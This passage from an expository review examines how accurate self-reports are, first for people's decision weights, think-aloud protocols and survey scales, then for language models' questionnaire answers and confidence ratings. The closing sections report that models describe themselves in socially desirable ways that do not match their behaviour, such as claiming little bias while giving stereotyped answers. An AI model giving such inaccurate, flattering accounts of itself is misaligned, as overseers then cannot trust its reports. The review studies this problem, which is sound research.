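They also read descriptions of three shortcuts, or heuristics, and said how well each described their own choices. The first is to go by a single attribute. The second is to give equal weight to every attribute that matters, so that a good kitchen counts as much as a quiet street. The third is to note only which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Someone can combine the third with either of the others but can't combine the first two, so there are six possible methods, including the full weighted sum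 with no shortcuts.

Morris and colleagues fitted all six models to each participant's choices. The full weighted sum is the most flexible and can fit almost any choices fairly well, so the statistical comparison penalises its flexibility. To check the procedure, they simulated choosers whose methods and weights they knew. The procedure identified the correct heuristics for more than 80% of these choosers and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

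The full weighted sum best described only about 40% of the participants. For each participant, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine stated weights with the nine fitted weights.

| Choices | Participants | Mean correlation | Mean correlation without single-attribute choosers | Reported the fully correct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | .80 | .75 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 251 | .86 | .82 | 36% |
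| Films | 235 | .57 | .52 | 47% |

These correlations are much higher than those in most earlier studies. Morris and colleagues think this is partly because the older analyses assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum. The counting example shows why that is plausible, but their experiments also differed from the older ones in the number of choices, the questions and the instruction to pay attention. The higher correlations therefore don't show how much of the increase comes from allowing for heuristics.

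About half the participants who chose between homes used only one attribute, compared with 15% of those who chose between films. If the tenant always takes the flat with the better kitchen, her fitted weights are 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the other eight attributes. The correlation between her stated and fitted weights is perfect if she names only the kitchen, and about −.13 if she names only one of the others. The published averages imply a mean correlation of roughly .85 to .90 for single-attribute choosers, so most, but not all, named the right attribute.

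Removing these people lowers the averages only slightly. A person who used three attributes might still get a high correlation just by knowing which six she ignored, so Morris and colleagues repeated the analysis with only each person's three most important attributes. The average correlations were .71 and .80 for homes and .42 for films. A correlation across three numbers is a very crude measure of any one person, but the averages suggest that participants knew something about the relative importance of the attributes they used, and less for films.

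The results for choice methods are weaker than they look. Morris and colleagues compare the 35%, 36% and 47% with a chance level of one in six. But if everyone had claimed to use the full weighted sum, about 40% would have been right, which is almost exactly the share who were right across the three studies. Better evidence that people knew something about their own methods is that those who had used a heuristic were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't. That difference could not have arisen if everyone had given the same answer.

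By contrast, a student thesis by Farber (2026) found little agreement between people's choices and their stated reasons. In the study, 471 people made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, then ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that seemed most important based on their choices, when random ranking would give about 11%. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, and Morris and colleagues used a hundred on the basis of simulations. Many of Farber's participants may have ranked their attributes correctly while the analysis estimated their weights incorrectly. Error in either the rankings or the estimated weights lowers the agreement between them, and psychologists have ways of correcting for this.

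### Deciders and observers

People might infer their weights from their own choices, or from common knowledge about homes and films. To test these explanations, Morris and colleagues ran two more studies with observers. Each observer saw all hundred pairs shown to one of the original participants, or deciders, and the choices that person made, then answered the same questions about that person. Unlike the deciders, observers earned more money for more accurate answers.

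The average correlation was .17 higher for deciders than for observers when the choices were between homes, and .25 higher when they were between films, so the observers averaged about .63 and .32. The observers clearly learned a good deal from the choices or from general knowledge, and some of the deciders' accuracy may have come from the same sources. Deciders were also more likely than observers to report the fully correct method.

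Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite three earlier studies, from the 1980s, in which people also explained themselves better than observers could. This advantage counts against Nisbett and Wilson's theory unless the people deciding had some other information that observers lacked.

A woman who has lived above a bar may know from experience that she can't stand noise. Morris and colleagues consider this kind of explanation and think it unlikely to account for the whole gap. If people were relying on experience, those who had chosen more homes or films in the past should have been more accurate, and they weren't. Observers who resembled their decider in age, sex and similar characteristics were also no more accurate than other observers. But this second finding is weak evidence about the woman who lived above the bar, because another woman of her age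 and income may not mind noise.

Her dislike of noise might also have caused both her choices and her report, in which case the report wouldn't be based on the choice process. Morris and colleagues suggest separating these possibilities by changing how people choose, in a way they couldn't predict, and seeing whether their reports change to match. For example, subtle visual cues can alter how people weigh attributes. Someone who correctly reported such a change couldn't be relying on what she already knew about her tastes.

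A computer calculated the fitted weights from the choices alone, so the observers' failure also doesn't mean that the weights were hidden from outsiders. The result shows that deciders had an advantage over human observers, who find it difficult to work out nine weights from a hundred choices. It can't show that deciders knew something about their weights that their behaviour didn't reveal, because the study had no other measure of the weights to compare their reports with.

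### Who was accurate, and who expected it

Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of .44 between stated and fitted weights. Only three predicted .80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of .32. The experts underestimated how well people knew their own weights, which was reasonable given the older literature. On average, they predicted that 36% of people would report the correct method, which was almost exactly right.

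Individual participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. How well the models fitted a person's choices, which method they used and how well they understood the questions together explained at most about a quarter of this variation. Neither questionnaires about introspection, including one on self-reflection and insight, nor tests of attention and reasoning consistently predicted accuracy.

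One likely reason is that an introspection questionnaire measures how much people reflect on themselves or how well they think they understand themselves. People can spend hours examining their motives and still be wrong, rarely getting feedback that would correct them, while someone with little interest in their inner life may know exactly how they chose between the homes. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish feeling that one has insight from having it. But a correlation across nine attributes is a noisy measure of one person's accuracy, and the noise would hide a weak relationship between accuracy and questionnaire scores. It could also account for some of the apparent differences between people.

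### Hidden influences

The conditions in these experiments favoured self-knowledge. The table named every attribute, so participants didn't have to notice for themselves that traffic, for example, might be affecting their choices. Soon after their last choice, they answered questions that listed the same nine attributes. They had also been watching how they chose, as instructed. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute may be harder to notice when nobody has spelled it out, and that people may weigh attributes differently when choosing real homes than when choosing from a table. In social choices, such as whom to hire, people may also have motives for not knowing or not admitting what influenced them. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) examines whether language models can also accurately describe what drives their decisions.

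The experiments also couldn't detect the effect of position, which Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had missed. Morris and colleagues put the two options in random order, and their models had no term for position. If a participant slightly favoured the home on the right, this would appear in the models as inconsistency and wouldn't count against her self-report. The researchers also excluded anyone who chose the same side in more than 80% of trials. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't reading, but it would also have removed anyone with a strong preference for one side.

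The shoppers had no good reason for their choice, since the pairs were identical. Newell and Shanks suggest that they went from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last, a rule that leads to the right-most pair. In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review, a philosopher asks why nobody reported this rule. He or she argues that identical goods strongly encourage confabulation, and that judging introspection by such cases is like judging colour vision in dim light. A fair test would need people whose reason the researcher already knows, and the philosopher doubts that anyone could arrange this. Weights fitted to people's choices come fairly close to giving the researcher that knowledge.

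Under the logistic formula, both sets of results can be true of the same person. Suppose the tenant's β is still 5, and being on the right adds 0.1 to a flat's utility. If two flats are identical, she takes the one on the right 62% of the time instead of 50%, so position changes at least 12 choices in every hundred. If the flat on the right is already better by 0.3, as flat B was with the researcher's weights, position raises her chance of taking it from 82% to 88%. If the flat on the right is already better by 1.0, position changes fewer than one choice in a hundred. In all three cases, she could report her weights for the commute, the kitchen and size perfectly and still be wrong if she said that position had no effect on her.

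## Reports made during a task, and how asking changes the task

In Morris and colleagues' study of choices between homes and between films, participants explained their choices only after making all hundred, and probably remembered few of them individually. Asking for reports during the task relies less on memory, but it may change what people do, a problem psychologists call reactivity.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that psychologists need a theory of how people produce a report before they can interpret it, just as a physicist needs at least a rough theory of the balance to interpret a weight. In their model, a person's short-term memory holds what she is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at once, and she can report those items directly. New items soon displace them. Only some items reach long-term memory, because storing a new one takes around eight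 to ten seconds. When she searches for one later, she may not find it or may find a similar one instead.

Some processes never pass through short-term memory, so people cannot report them even as they happen. Recognising a familiar word may take less than a tenth of a second, and only the result enters short-term memory. Practice has a similar effect because people stop attending to the steps in between as they get better at a task.

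Ericsson and Simon accept that the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were often wrong, but attribute this to the questions, which asked for information that people had never attended to and so had to infer. Jäkel and Schreiber (2013), in *Introspection in Problem Solving*, add that some people in Maier's two-cord experiment may have noticed the swinging cord and then forgotten it after it gave them the idea. If they had been talking as they worked, some might have mentioned it. But not mentioning it would have been only weak evidence that they hadn't noticed it, because people who think aloud leave a lot out.

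### Thinking aloud through a multiplication

Ericsson and Simon illustrate their model by listing what might pass through someone's short-term memory as she multiplies 17 by 45. If she thought aloud, she might say: "Forty-five times seven. Seven fives, thirty-five, carry the three. Three hundred and fifteen. Plus four fifty. Seven sixty-five."

A researcher can learn from this that she split 17 into 7 and 10, started with the 7 and carried a three. If she had answered 735, her words would probably show that she forgot the three and got 285 instead of 315. The answer alone doesn't reveal her method, because she could also have reached 765 by subtracting 85 from 850. But she probably wouldn't mention 315 unless she had worked it out.

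Her words are much better evidence than a "yes" to the question "Did you multiply by seven first?" Ericsson and Simon point out that someone can say yes without consulting her memory. They give more weight to a step that a person mentions unprompted, particularly if it fits the problem and the rest of her behaviour.

She doesn't say how she knew that seven fives are thirty-five, and according to the model she couldn't, because the answer came straight from long-term memory. She also skips from 35 to 315 without mentioning the 28, and doesn't explain why she used this method instead of the subtraction. Ericsson and Simon note that people who think aloud generally don't give reasons or motives unless instructed to, so a researcher who wants reasons must infer them from the steps or ask for them.

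### Speaking and explaining

The model distinguishes three levels of verbalisation, with a different prediction for each.

| Level | What the person does | Example | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speaks words already in mind | Saying "carry the three" during a sum | None, not even on speed |
| 2 | Puts other content into words | Naming shapes during a visual puzzle | Slower, with the same steps |
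| 3 | Explains, or selects what to report | Giving a reason for every move | Possibly different steps and results |

Selecting what to report belongs in the same category as explaining because both add work to the task. A driver who has to report every hazard must check whether each thing she notices counts as one.

Researchers test these predictions by comparing people who speak during a task with people who do it silently. In a 1973 study by Karpf that Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature, such as size or colour, distinguished the correct letter in a series of pairs. They solved about as many problems as 20 silent people but took about 50% longer, as the model predicts for visual material.

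*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 such comparisons with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than people who worked silently. Both kinds of speaking tended to make tasks take longer. These results support the model, although an average near zero could also come from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

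Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found that thinking aloud can change how well people do a task. They gave 24 students four tasks, including adding three three-digit numbers in their heads and choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff. For example, a 54% chance of $4.30 is worth slightly more than a 32% chance of $6.90. Students who thought aloud chose the better gamble 20 percentage points more often than silent students, but their accuracy on the additions was 14 points lower. Across the four tasks combined, thinking aloud had no significant effect on accuracy.

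Ericsson and Simon had warned that speaking could disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on short-term memory, so the students' worse performance at addition doesn't count against them. The improvement on the gambles is a problem for them, because the numbers were easy to say and the students were told only to report their thoughts. Russo and colleagues suggest that the students may have worked harder because someone would hear their mistakes. Hearing their own partial results may also have helped, somewhat as a chain of thought keeps a language model's earlier steps available to it.

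But each of these accuracy figures comes from only six students, and the students who did a given task aloud were not the same ones who did it in silence. The analysis allowed for some students being more accurate overall, but not for some being especially good at gambles.

The effect may also depend on who is speaking. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Russo and colleagues had found no significant effect on the same kind of puzzle among students. They recommend including a silent group in every study that uses thinking aloud, because researchers can't yet predict from theory when it is harmless.

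People who think aloud may solve problems differently from people who work silently, even if both groups are equally accurate. Allen Newell and Simon therefore compared the steps that people took when searching for proofs in logic. Seven people who thought aloud explored essentially the same possibilities as 64 who worked silently. This is better evidence that speaking did not change their method than equal scores would be.

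### What a request for reasons does

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, people move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In 1962, Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith asked some people to state a reason for every move as they practised with up to five disks. These people used fewer moves than others during practice and did much better on a six-disk version afterwards. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people who stated their reasons only to themselves improved as much as people who said them aloud, and neither group took longer than people who gave no reasons. The improvement therefore seems to have come from looking for a reason, rather than from speaking or taking extra time.

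Jäkel and Schreiber describe a similar result with a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Those who had to explain their reasoning on a version about familiar things usually carried the solution over to an abstract version. The transfer rate was 90% with explanations and 27% without. Explaining can also make people less likely to solve some puzzles that require sudden insight, but Jäkel and Schreiber consider that effect small by comparison.

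This is useful to teachers but a problem for anyone who wants to know why people normally move the disks as they do. Suppose a participant says, "I'm moving the small disk to free the big one." That may be why she is making the move, but she may have planned it only because she knew she would have to give a reason. Her report would then be accurate and grounded, but the researcher would learn little from it about how people play when nobody asks for their reasons.

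Asking people for reasons can also change what they like. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who hadn't. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some first analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think that the students who analysed their reasons relied on poor criteria that the analysis had brought to mind, while those who evaluated everything came to see smaller differences between the courses.

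Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for whether someone likes a jam, and 49 students is a small sample. But the important result for self-report is that the preferences changed, whether or not they got worse. Suppose a student likes one jam best and, when asked why, can think only of its texture. A second jam is smoother, so she now prefers it and gives texture as the reason. Texture may well be the reason for her new preference, but it doesn't explain why she liked the first jam.

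In a follow-up, *Introspecting about reasons can reduce post-choice satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues used a standard closer to people's own tastes and reported that thinking about reasons can leave people less satisfied with what they choose. Wilson and colleagues concede that a change of attitude needn't be harmful and that the new attitude might even be better informed, but they expect harm because they assume that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone.

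The students who evaluated every attribute of every course were doing something similar to the people who chose homes from a table of nine attributes. The enforced wait before each choice and the instruction to watch how they chose may have encouraged them to choose more deliberately, which is easier to report.

### Reports given straight afterwards

One way to limit reactivity is to let people finish in silence and question them immediately. Russo and colleagues tried this too, but the students had apparently forgotten a lot within seconds. With only their answer in front of them, they made an average of 4.6 statements about how they had solved a pattern puzzle, compared with 17.7 when thinking aloud. For addition, they made 7.6 instead of 10.1.

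But when the students could see the original sum again, they made 13.3 statements about it, more than when they thought aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that they partly reconstructed what they had done, although the students may have left steps out while thinking aloud. Someone who reworks a sum will usually list the right steps, so her report can be accurate without coming from her memory of the first attempt. Waiting didn't remove reactivity either, because on some tasks, knowing that they would have to report afterwards affected the students' speed or accuracy.

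A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" makes people more likely to reconstruct what they did. Ericsson and Simon suggest that after a long series of problems, someone might answer by generalising from the few she remembers, solving one again, or saying how one ought to solve them. They contrast this with researchers asking pilots returning from combat to think of one occasion when they felt acute disorientation or vertigo, and to describe what they saw, heard or felt that brought it on.

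Even an immediate report about a single event can leave something out. Corallo and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on Introspection*, asked people after each trial of a simple task to estimate how long they had taken. When people had only one task, their estimates closely tracked their real response times. In another experiment, two tasks came so close together that one delayed the other, and people's estimates completely omitted this delay. For example, with invented figures, someone might take 0.5 seconds to classify a number when that is her only task and 0.8 seconds when she must also respond to a tone, but estimate 0.5 seconds both times.

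Corallo and colleagues conclude that people's estimates of their response times reflect how long their central processing resources were available for the task. On this account, people don't notice the delay while a task waits for those resources. An observer with a stopwatch would have measured that delay, and so would have known more about it than the person did. Even people who time their responses accurately may not know what caused those responses.

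### Describing a moment without explaining it

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has participants carry a device that beeps at random moments and describe whatever they were experiencing when it beeped. He avoids asking them about causes. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, points out that his method includes the interruptions and coaching that Nisbett and Wilson hadn't tried.

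He doesn't ask people why they had an experience, what in their surroundings produced it, or whether it was typical of them. He argues that people would have to infer the answers, whereas they have direct access to what they are aware of at a given moment. His method is therefore narrower than Petitmengin's interviews, which ask people how they made a choice.

Hurlburt also doubts that thinking aloud captures experience well. His participants may need half an hour to describe one second of experience, and they often report experiencing several things at once, such as a visual image and words, while a speaker can say only one thing at a time. Ericsson and Simon could accept much of this, since they never claimed that people say everything they are attending to. But it counts against treating what people say as a full record of their thoughts.

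Studies can get very different results even when they ask people only about the present moment. Hurlburt (2018) describes two studies of how often people silently say the words to themselves as they read. Readers reported doing so about 59% of the time in a study by Moore and Schwitzgebel, but only about 3% of the time in one by Hurlburt and his colleagues. Different ways of asking may explain much of this gap. Without an independent measure of inner speech, researchers can't tell from these figures which study is more accurate.

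If a beep had prompted the tenant to report her thoughts during the viewing, she might have said she was picturing her walk to the office. This would be good evidence that she thought about the commute, but not that it decided her choice. If someone had instead asked her during the viewing why she liked the flat, she would have had less time to forget her reasons than when her friend asked later. But she might have thought of the commute only because she needed an answer, and then taken the flat because of it. A researcher could test for this effect by asking a random half of the people viewing a flat why they like it, then checking whether their choices differ from those of the other half. Like the experiments with planted causes, this would reveal only an average effect.

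## Rating scales and questionnaires

The tenant's friend could ask her to rate how much the commute mattered, from 0 to 10, instead of asking why she took the flat. An 8 looks more exact than "It's ten minutes from work", and a researcher can average it with other people's answers. But answering with a number gives the tenant no better access to the cause of her choice.

Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, divide answering a survey question into four tasks: working out what the question means, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement, and reporting it using the answers offered. They argue that the list of answers can influence the first three tasks as well as the reporting, because people treat a questionnaire as one side of a conversation and expect everything in it to be relevant. Survey researchers typically assume that the list affects only the reporting.

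### Errors on the way to an answer

In a German survey that Schwarz and Hippler describe, adults rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the researchers numbered the points from 0 to 10, 34% chose 0 to 5. When they numbered the same points from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent −5 to 0. Follow-up experiments indicated that people took "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it was labelled 0, but failure when it was labelled −5. Similarly, the tenant might rate the kitchen's influence 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 but reject the equivalent −3 on a scale from −5 to +5, because a negative number would suggest that the kitchen put her off.

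People who understand a question may still not remember the answer. Markus Prior, a political scientist, used experiments in two representative surveys to find out why people overstate how much television news they watch. He concluded that they couldn't remember and used flawed rules to infer an answer, not that they were trying to look well informed or answering carelessly.

When people have to estimate, they may use the answer options as a guide. In a 1985 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, 132 people reported how much television they watched each day. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". In the first group, 16.2% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% in the second. With so few people, the true difference could be from about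 7 to 36 percentage points. Schwarz and Hippler explain that evenings in front of the television blend together in memory, so people assume that the middle of the scale is typical and place themselves around it. The effect disappears if people can refresh their memories first, for example with a programme guide.

The scale also changed how important people thought television was. According to *Response scales*, the original article, the first group reported watching less television but rated it as more important in their lives. They presumably inferred from ticking a box near the top of the scale that they watched more than most people. A rating of importance can therefore depend on the answer options for an earlier question.

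An earlier item can have a similar effect. People rated various drinks as more typically German after considering vodka than after considering beer. A tenant might likewise rate her commute as less important after rating the importance of a safe neighbourhood than after rating that of the front door's colour.

People may also change their answer when they report it to make a better impression, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Prior found that this didn't explain why people exaggerated how much news they watched, but Schwarz and Hippler cite a 1977 study in which people substantially under-reported sensitive behaviour when they had to pick from a list.

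### What 7 out of 10 means

Suppose two tenants both rate the commute 7 out of 10. One reserves 10 for things she would never compromise on, and the other gives 10 to anything she likes, so the commute may matter much more to the first. A 7 also needn't mean twice as much as a 3.5, because renumbering the scale from −5 to +5 would turn those ratings into 2 and −1.5.

On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only the order, as with places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal amounts, as with temperatures in Celsius. Saying that one amount is twice another also requires a zero that means none, as with minutes of travel. If ratings are only ordinal, any rescaling that keeps them in the same order represents them equally well. Such a rescaling can change which of two groups has the higher average, as in these invented ratings of how much the commute mattered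 to tenants in two parts of a city.

| Tenants | Ratings | Mean | Mean after squaring each rating | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 36.0 | 6 |
| South | 3, 5, 9 | 5.7 | 38.3 | 5 |

The commute matters more in the north than in the south according to the original ratings, but squaring the ratings reverses the order. Squaring would be appropriate if the gap between an 8 and a 9 represented a larger difference in importance than the gap between a 2 and a 3, and the ratings don't show whether it does.

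*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) applies this argument to research on happiness. Many surveys offer only three answers, "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. Without further assumptions, a researcher can be sure that one group is happier on average only if nobody in that group chose the lowest answer and nobody in the other group chose the highest.

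Researchers therefore usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this isn't enough to rank the groups by mean happiness. If a group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and we rescale each person's happiness x to e^(cx), the group's new mean is e^(cμ + c²σ²/2). A larger c stretches the top of the scale more, which favours the group with the greater spread. For example, a group with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2 overtakes one with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 once c exceeds a third. Stretching the bottom of the scale favours the group with the smaller spread. So unless the spreads are exactly equal, some rescaling will reverse the order of the means.

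The amount of rescaling needed varies. In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examine the finding that Americans' average happiness did not rise with national income between 1973 and 2006. Stretching the bottom of the scale with a c of about 0.68 was enough to remove the slight downward trend, but an upward trend that was significant at the usual threshold required a c of 2.25.

One reply, *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019), uses medians, which keep their order under any such rescaling, as they do in the table. But the median for the south would be the same if the tenant who answered 9 had answered 6, so it doesn't reflect how strongly she feels.

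Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked how often the problem matters in practice. They found experimentally that most people use scales in a nearly linear way, then reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing. They could reverse about 60% of the results if they allowed any rescaling that preserved order, but only about 25% if the rescaling also had to be plausible. The relative sizes of effects were less secure, because even plausible rescalings substantially changed how much income it would take to make up for unemployment. Similarly, if a tenant rates the commute 8 and the kitchen 4, we shouldn't conclude that the commute matters twice as much to her.

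### Weights from rankings

Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts how economists once gave up on measuring feelings and began to associate utility with preferences. Under some conditions, economists can derive from preferences the numbers that ratings don't provide.

Suppose the tenant is indifferent between a flat 10 minutes from work with a medium kitchen and one 20 minutes away with a large kitchen. She is also indifferent between 20 minutes with a medium kitchen and 40 minutes with a large one. Each time, the better kitchen exactly makes up for the longer commute. If commute and kitchen contribute separately to how good a flat is, going from 10 to 20 minutes must be as bad for her as going from 20 to 40. She hasn't put a number on anything, but the researcher now knows the relative size of the two increases in commute and can measure both against the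 kitchen improvement.

This is the idea behind additive conjoint measurement, which the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out in 1964. Its advantage over a bare rating is that a researcher can test the assumption that the attributes contribute separately. If the tenant prefers the shorter commute when both kitchens are large, she must also prefer it when both are small. A less obvious test, called double cancellation, combines two preferences:

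- She prefers 10 minutes with a medium kitchen to 20 minutes with a large one.
- She prefers 20 minutes with a small kitchen to 30 minutes with a medium one.

Each time, she accepts a kitchen one size smaller to save 10 minutes. She must therefore prefer 10 minutes with a small kitchen to 30 minutes with a large one.

Luce and Tukey proved that if someone's ranking passes these tests, a researcher can give every commute and every kitchen a number so that the totals reproduce the ranking. The proof also requires that the options vary finely enough to produce ties like those above, and that no difference in one attribute is infinitely more important than a difference in the other. The numbers form an interval scale, so the researcher can choose the zero points and the unit, but squaring the numbers would generally give totals that no longer match the ranking.

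The model of fitted weights was based on the assumption that attributes add up. A tenant who takes whichever flat is better on more attributes may not even rank the flats consistently, because she may prefer flat A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of weights can reproduce those preferences, but she could still rate every attribute from 0 to 10 without anyone noticing a problem.

People make mistakes, so a researcher has to decide whether a failed test means that the attributes don't combine additively or that the tenant misread an option. Her ranking of imaginary flats, like choices from a table of homes, may also be a poor guide to her real choices. The numbers can't be used to tell whether the commute matters more to her than to another tenant, because each person's scale has its own unit.

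### Questionnaires for language models

A researcher can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, which makes it easy to test how the format affects the answer. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the order of the response options for a random half of the samples. This changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas response order usually has modest effects on people. The underlying model was small, with 3.5 billion parameters. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports order effects in every model tested on 134 four-option questions.

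People also tend to agree with statements whatever their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for this tendency in five models, using nine tasks in English, German and Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that those models leaned towards "no" in English. Its own tests found strong leanings towards "yes" in some models and "no" in others. Reversing the wording of half the items can cancel out either tendency in a total score, but not in the answer to a single question such as "Did the hint affect you?"

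Post-training seems to make models describe themselves in more socially desirable ways. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after post-training. Afterwards, the models rated themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. A model that scored one standard deviation higher on openness had about 4.4 times the odds of being a post-trained version, while one that scored one standard deviation higher on neuroticism had about 70% lower odds.

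Post-training could also have changed the models' behaviour, in which case the new ratings might be accurate. Han and colleagues therefore compared the self-ratings of twelve post-trained models with their behaviour on five tasks, such as a gambling game and a test of whether they changed their answers to match a user's opinion. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people predicts, where chance would give 50%. Instructing models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had little consistent effect on whether they adopted users' opinions.

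Human personality traits may be a poor way to describe language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The self-ratings were highly reliable, but their correlation with the human ratings averaged only .09 across five traits (95% interval −.07 to .18). For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded.

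The human raters could evidently see differences between the models, because their ratings correlated .51 with those of other language models acting as judges. Self-ratings matched human ratings most closely for verbosity, with a correlation of .40. Even there, the true correlation could be zero because the sample included only 25 models, and self-rated verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote. The models' rankings on agree-or-disagree items were also unrelated to their rankings on multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies.

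Questions about specific intentions predict behaviour better, at least at first. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions, such as how carefully they intended to turn over cards in a gambling game. They tested each model under 54 combinations of settings, instructions and questionnaire versions, and checked whether stronger reported intentions went with matching behaviour. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was .40 across tasks on risk, honesty and giving in to others, close to the figure for people's intentions to exercise. Broad personality traits did not predict the models' behaviour.

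When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the correlation between them fell only from .67 to .53 for honesty, but from .47 to about zero for giving in to others. Nine of the 11 models no longer showed a reliable positive relationship overall. For giving in to others, the questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict, a form of reactivity.

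A fourth task measured stereotyped associations. The more strongly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. The correlation was −.59 when the self-report and the task were in the same conversation and −.66 when they were in separate ones. On this task, a researcher who took the socially desirable answers at face value would have predicted the opposite pattern.

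*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices between courses of action in scenarios based on Reddit posts. The correlation between the two was .32 for ten language models and .41 for 47 people. Each model's or person's profile covers only ten values, so this difference is no evidence that people know their values better than models do. Rewording the prompt changed the models' questionnaire scores more than their choices (typical variation of 9.3% and 2.5%, respectively).

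A rating of confidence is easier to check than a rating of importance, because probability gives the number an agreed meaning. If a model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

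Guessing among four options and always saying 25% would give an average score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than this baseline, and the worst scored 0.367. A model can also score better by knowing more of the answers, so the scores don't measure self-knowledge alone. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that in a different test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost all its answers, but models that claimed such confidence were right far less often than that.

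A model can give poor confidence ratings even when it has the relevant information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies one signal in the activations of several models that tracks whether an answer is correct, and another that tracks the confidence the model states. The two were almost unrelated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the first signal made it four to seven times better calibrated.

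### Lists and open questions

A list of reasons makes answers comparable because everyone responds to the same items. It also brings up things that people might otherwise leave out. Schwarz and Hippler cite a study by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in which people named security as an important feature of a job 13% less often when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list. Some people may have left security out because it seemed too obvious to mention, while others may have thought of it only because it was on the list. Similarly, in the detergent study, far more students accepted the word pairs as a reason than mentioned them unprompted.

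A list of reasons can also leave some out, and people rarely use the "other" box to add them. If Nisbett and Wilson had only asked shoppers to rate the importance of sheerness, colour and weave, nobody could have answered that the position of the stockings mattered. Their open question allowed that answer, although nobody gave it.

Someone has to sort open answers into categories before counting them, and even a low error rate can badly distort the totals. Suppose 20 of 200 tenants say they chose their flat for the commute, and a coder misclassifies one in ten of both the commute answers and the rest, perhaps because "it's convenient" could refer to the office or the shops. She will find 18 of the 20 and wrongly add 18 of the other 180, so she will report 36. Comparing the work of two independent coders can show how often they disagree, but both may misread the same answer.

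A researcher can use both formats if the open question comes first, so that the list can't suggest an answer to it. If a tenant doesn't mention the commute but then rates it 9 out of 10, the researcher at least knows that the rating may be partly due to the list.

The wording of an open answer can also show where the answer came from, as it did when a participant in the choice blindness experiment praised a solemn woman's smile. If the participant had only rated the smile's importance from 0 to 10, the researchers could not have known this.

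## Language models: does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

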